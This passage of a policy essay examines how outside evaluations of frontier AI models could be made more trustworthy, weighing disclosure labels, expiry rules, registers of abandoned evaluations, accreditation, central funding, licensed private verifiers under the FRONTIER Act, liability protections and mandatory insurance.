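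But the guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and tests of how models tend to behave, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Much of METR's work is therefore outside its scope. It also sets no minimum amount of testing and no priorities for evaluators who are short of money.

Readers may skip a long list of omissions as boilerplate. In the Procampa experiment, one sentence about the most important unknown was enough to change many doctors' beliefs. Evaluators could likewise put the omission most likely to mislead readers beside the result and list the others in the body of the report. For METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, the sentence beside the result might be "METR did not assess whether the model is aligned."

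Developers would still have to repeat the sentence. An evaluator could make this a condition of using its name in a system card or press release, though an evaluator that depends on a few developers for access may struggle to insist. The FRONTIER Act would legally require developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes the extent to which a third party helped assess it. They could not knowingly "convey a false impression" about the third party's role. The bill lists this separately from making an inaccurate statement, so a sentence could apparently break the rule even if every word were true.

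Of these proposals, this one most directly addresses how Anthropic summarised METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1. A statement that outside testing agreed with the company's view might give a false impression if most of the evidence came from the company. But a regulator would have to prove that the developer knew this, and the bill protects statements made reasonably and in good faith. The rule also covers only the required report, so a company could still write a misleading announcement.

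### When the model changes

If a developer changes a model after testing, even a well-labelled evaluation can lend credibility to a version it didn't cover. Under an expiry rule, the evaluation would be labelled with the version tested and would lapse when the developer made a significant change.

The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model. Adding a feature or releasing the model's weights would count if the change made a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. An IVO that decided its earlier favourable finding was no longer valid would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. This is stricter than a fixed expiry date, since a report could lose its validity long before the next one was due.

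Developers update their models too often for a very strict rule to work. If a company released an update every two weeks and each needed ten business days of testing, evaluators would finish testing each version just as the next one replaced it. The company might respond by delaying security fixes or buying the quickest test available.

A better rule would separate routine changes from important ones, as the FRONTIER Act and the EU Code both try to do. It should also compare each new version with the last one that outsiders fully tested. If it only required each version to score within two points of the previous one, five updates could raise the score by ten points without triggering a new evaluation.

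Some commercial certificates already require regular retesting. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, have announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's data controls with a certificate called AIUC-1. AIUC-1 testers examine the AI agents themselves and retest them every quarter, according to Desai.

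This combination gives customers two kinds of evidence, and the retests limit how long a result can remain out of date. But an agent could change the day after a test and go nearly three months without another. The joint offering could also create a new form of borrowed credibility if customers assume the accountants' long experience with SOC 2 extends to testing AI agents. A badge would need to show which part each firm checked and whether the SOC 2 report was Type 1 or Type 2.

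The organisations promoting the offering have an interest in its success. The AICPA represents the accountants who sell SOC 2 examinations, and AIUC gains when companies want its certificate. Desai, who calls the offering "a promising step", also sells AI assurance. Buyers would learn more from a study, like Edelman's of websites with privacy seals, that compared how often certified and uncertified agents fail.

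### A register of evaluations that stopped

Labels and expiry dates apply only to published evaluations. A public register could reveal the unpublished ones by listing each evaluation when it begins, along with its developer, evaluator and planned scope. The evaluator would later add the result or record that the work had stopped. Medicine uses clinical trial registers for this purpose, and Fathom lists them among the practices AI evaluation should copy.

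Suppose ten developers agree to an assessment and three withdraw after seeing unfavourable drafts. The public sees only the seven favourable reports. With a register, readers would also see that three evaluations began but did not finish. They could not conclude that all three models were dangerous, but they would know that the published reports were a selected group.

A register could also show when an evaluator had quietly narrowed its work. If an entry in June listed tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the report in August covered only cyberattacks, a reader could ask why the biological weapons tests were missing. The network's July guidance recommends preregistration, a related practice in which evaluators settle their aims and methods before collecting data, but it doesn't require them to put the plan on a public register.

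Companies would have reasons to resist a register. An entry might reveal an unannounced model, and a developer might withdraw for an innocent reason, such as cancelling the product. METR let companies leave its *Frontier Risk Report* without being named. If a register had prevented that, some might never have taken part, and the public would have lost a deep assessment while learning more about who had refused one.

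Delaying publication would protect unannounced products, and the evaluator could record the reason for a withdrawal. Neither measure would help much if a company wanted to hide a bad result. A register would therefore work best alongside a legal duty to undergo evaluation, because a company could then no longer avoid the register by declining to start an evaluation.

The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of developers but apparently not one of assessments. It would require an IVO to send each finished report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not read an unfavourable report and then withhold it from the government. The developer might still press the IVO to soften its findings during the assessment.

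### Who is qualified, and on what terms

Accreditation addresses a different fear, that incompetent evaluators will benefit from the profession's good reputation. An outside body would examine evaluators' skills, methods and independence before they could offer certain services. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies often turn to a few well-known evaluators, which makes it hard for capable newcomers to find work.

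Other certificates give good reason for caution about accreditation. RINA was accredited when it certified the Karachi factory, and a government had designated TÜV Rheinland to assess medical devices. Accreditation can show that a firm is able to do careful work without showing that it did so in a particular case. It might also increase borrowed credibility by adding an official body's name to a light evaluation.

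The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these failures. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to describe its methods and name any subcontractors it planned to use. A subcontractor would have the same duties as the IVO, which would remain fully responsible for the report. Under this rule, RINA could not have blamed a separate firm, but a subcontractor could still visit at the wrong time or ask the wrong questions.

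The government could also order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. This is a stronger safeguard than checking the IVO's qualifications because it tests the work. Its effect would depend on how often officials used the power. If they repeated one assessment in 50, an IVO that did a careless assessment every six months could expect to go 25 years before one was repeated.

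The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has drafted a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. These conditions are meant to keep developers from influencing the findings or withholding what evaluators need. They do not set a minimum amount of testing, so a ten-day test and a year-long assessment could both meet them.

A voluntary standard is hard to enforce when developers can choose another evaluator, but it gives evaluators more bargaining power than each would have alone. A developer that rejects one evaluator's demand to publish freely gains less by going to another that makes the same demand. AEF-1 could help in this way only if most of the evaluators that developers respect insist on it and readers can find out when one has made an exception.

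### Who pays and who chooses

Many outside assessors are small and risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. One remedy is to collect fees from developers in a central fund and have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Gujarat's experiment with pollution auditors is good evidence that this can work.

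The FRONTIER Act would make compliance auditors only partly independent of large developers. A developer could not make its auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. But the developer would still hire the auditor, so an auditor who receives $1 million whatever the report concludes may still soften it in the hope of being rehired the next year.

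Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where many firms could measure chimney smoke. If only three of 20 evaluators understand a particular danger, choosing at random from all 20 would usually pick one who doesn't. The assigning body could first shortlist evaluators with the right skills and no conflicts of interest, then choose among them at random. But with only three names on the list, evaluators would expect to evaluate the same developers again and might still value a reputation for being easy to work with.

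Changing who pays does not by itself make an evaluation more thorough. Suppose a fund pays $1 million for an assessment that costs $900,000 to do properly and $300,000 to do badly. An evaluator that does it properly earns $100,000, and one that cuts corners earns $700,000. The evaluator no longer needs to please the developer, but it has a reason to do as little as the fund will accept. The back-checks in Gujarat reduced this temptation, and a fund for AI evaluations would need similar checks.

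A central fund also gives power to whoever runs it. Government officials might favour evaluators who agree with them, or cut the budget after an embarrassing report. A levy set by law and a board with fixed terms would reduce these risks, though not remove them. An evaluator paid from a general fund still has less to fear from criticising any one company.

### The dispute over private verifiers

Supporters of licensed private verifiers think governments understand advanced AI too poorly to write good technical rules and cannot revise them quickly enough. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set goals and license private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed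 SB 813, has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to create "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Verifiers would compete to develop better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed. On this view, a law that fixed the length or content of every evaluation would soon be outdated.

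LawAI accepts much of this reasoning but objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier could then attract customers by being cheap and undemanding. Credit rating agencies are the obvious example of this risk, though researchers dispute whether competition made their ratings worse.

The supporters' answer depends on the threat of losing a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless the IVO had found the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. An IVO could also lose its licence for not following its approved methods. It would therefore have more to lose than an ordinary consultant who disappoints a few clients.

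Disasters alone would be a poor guide to which licences to revoke. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing such an incident in a year under a careless verifier, and a 0.5% chance under a careful one. If each verifier oversaw six developers for five years, there would be a 74% chance of no such incident under the careless verifier and an 86% chance under the careful one. Officials would therefore need to examine the verifiers' work before anything went wrong.

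They would also need good records to examine. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article for accountants, Germer (2026) complains that the bill does not provide for records made at the time of events or for truly independent verification, so oversight "begins too late". The bill would make developers and IVOs keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years. That would help an official check what an IVO had seen, but the official could not recover a decision that the company never wrote down.

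The threat of lawsuits from people harmed by a bad evaluation could give verifiers another reason to be careful. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove this threat. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that carelessly missed an obvious discrepancy, as French courts found TÜV had done, would probably owe nothing.

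There are reasons to give verifiers some protection from liability. One claim over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small evaluator, and Fathom argues that unlimited liability discourages firms from entering the market. Liability can also make audits narrower. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, reports one commenter's view that auditors who could be liable for false assurance should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor might then confirm that a company had a security policy without judging whether it worked.

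A less sweeping rule could protect evaluators who do competent work within a clearly stated scope, while leaving them liable for negligence. They would have good reason to describe that scope accurately, because they could lose the protection by making vague or exaggerated claims. Courts would still have to decide what counted as competent, which is difficult while the profession has so few agreed standards.

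SB 813 would have protected developers rather than verifiers. A certificate would have been valuable even if nobody believed it, as high ratings were when regulations rewarded investors for holding highly rated securities. A developer's lawyers would have cared mainly about whether the certificate met the legal requirements. If those requirements allowed light evaluations, the law would have rewarded them as much as full ones.

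LawAI proposes that developers instead carry mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, with a 2% chance of a full claim each year. If a $1 million evaluation found problems and fixing them halved that chance, the insurer would save an average of $10 million a year. It would therefore have a strong reason to demand the evaluation and to examine the work itself rather than rely on the evaluator's name.

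The insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If the disaster caused $50 billion of harm, a $1 billion policy would cover only a fiftieth of it. Suppose a further evaluation cost $12 million and cut the annual chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected losses by about $5 million a year for the insurer and about $250 million for the public, so on a one-year policy the insurer would not pay for it. Insurers also have little past data on AI catastrophes for estimating these chances, and may have to rely on the same evaluators as everyone else.
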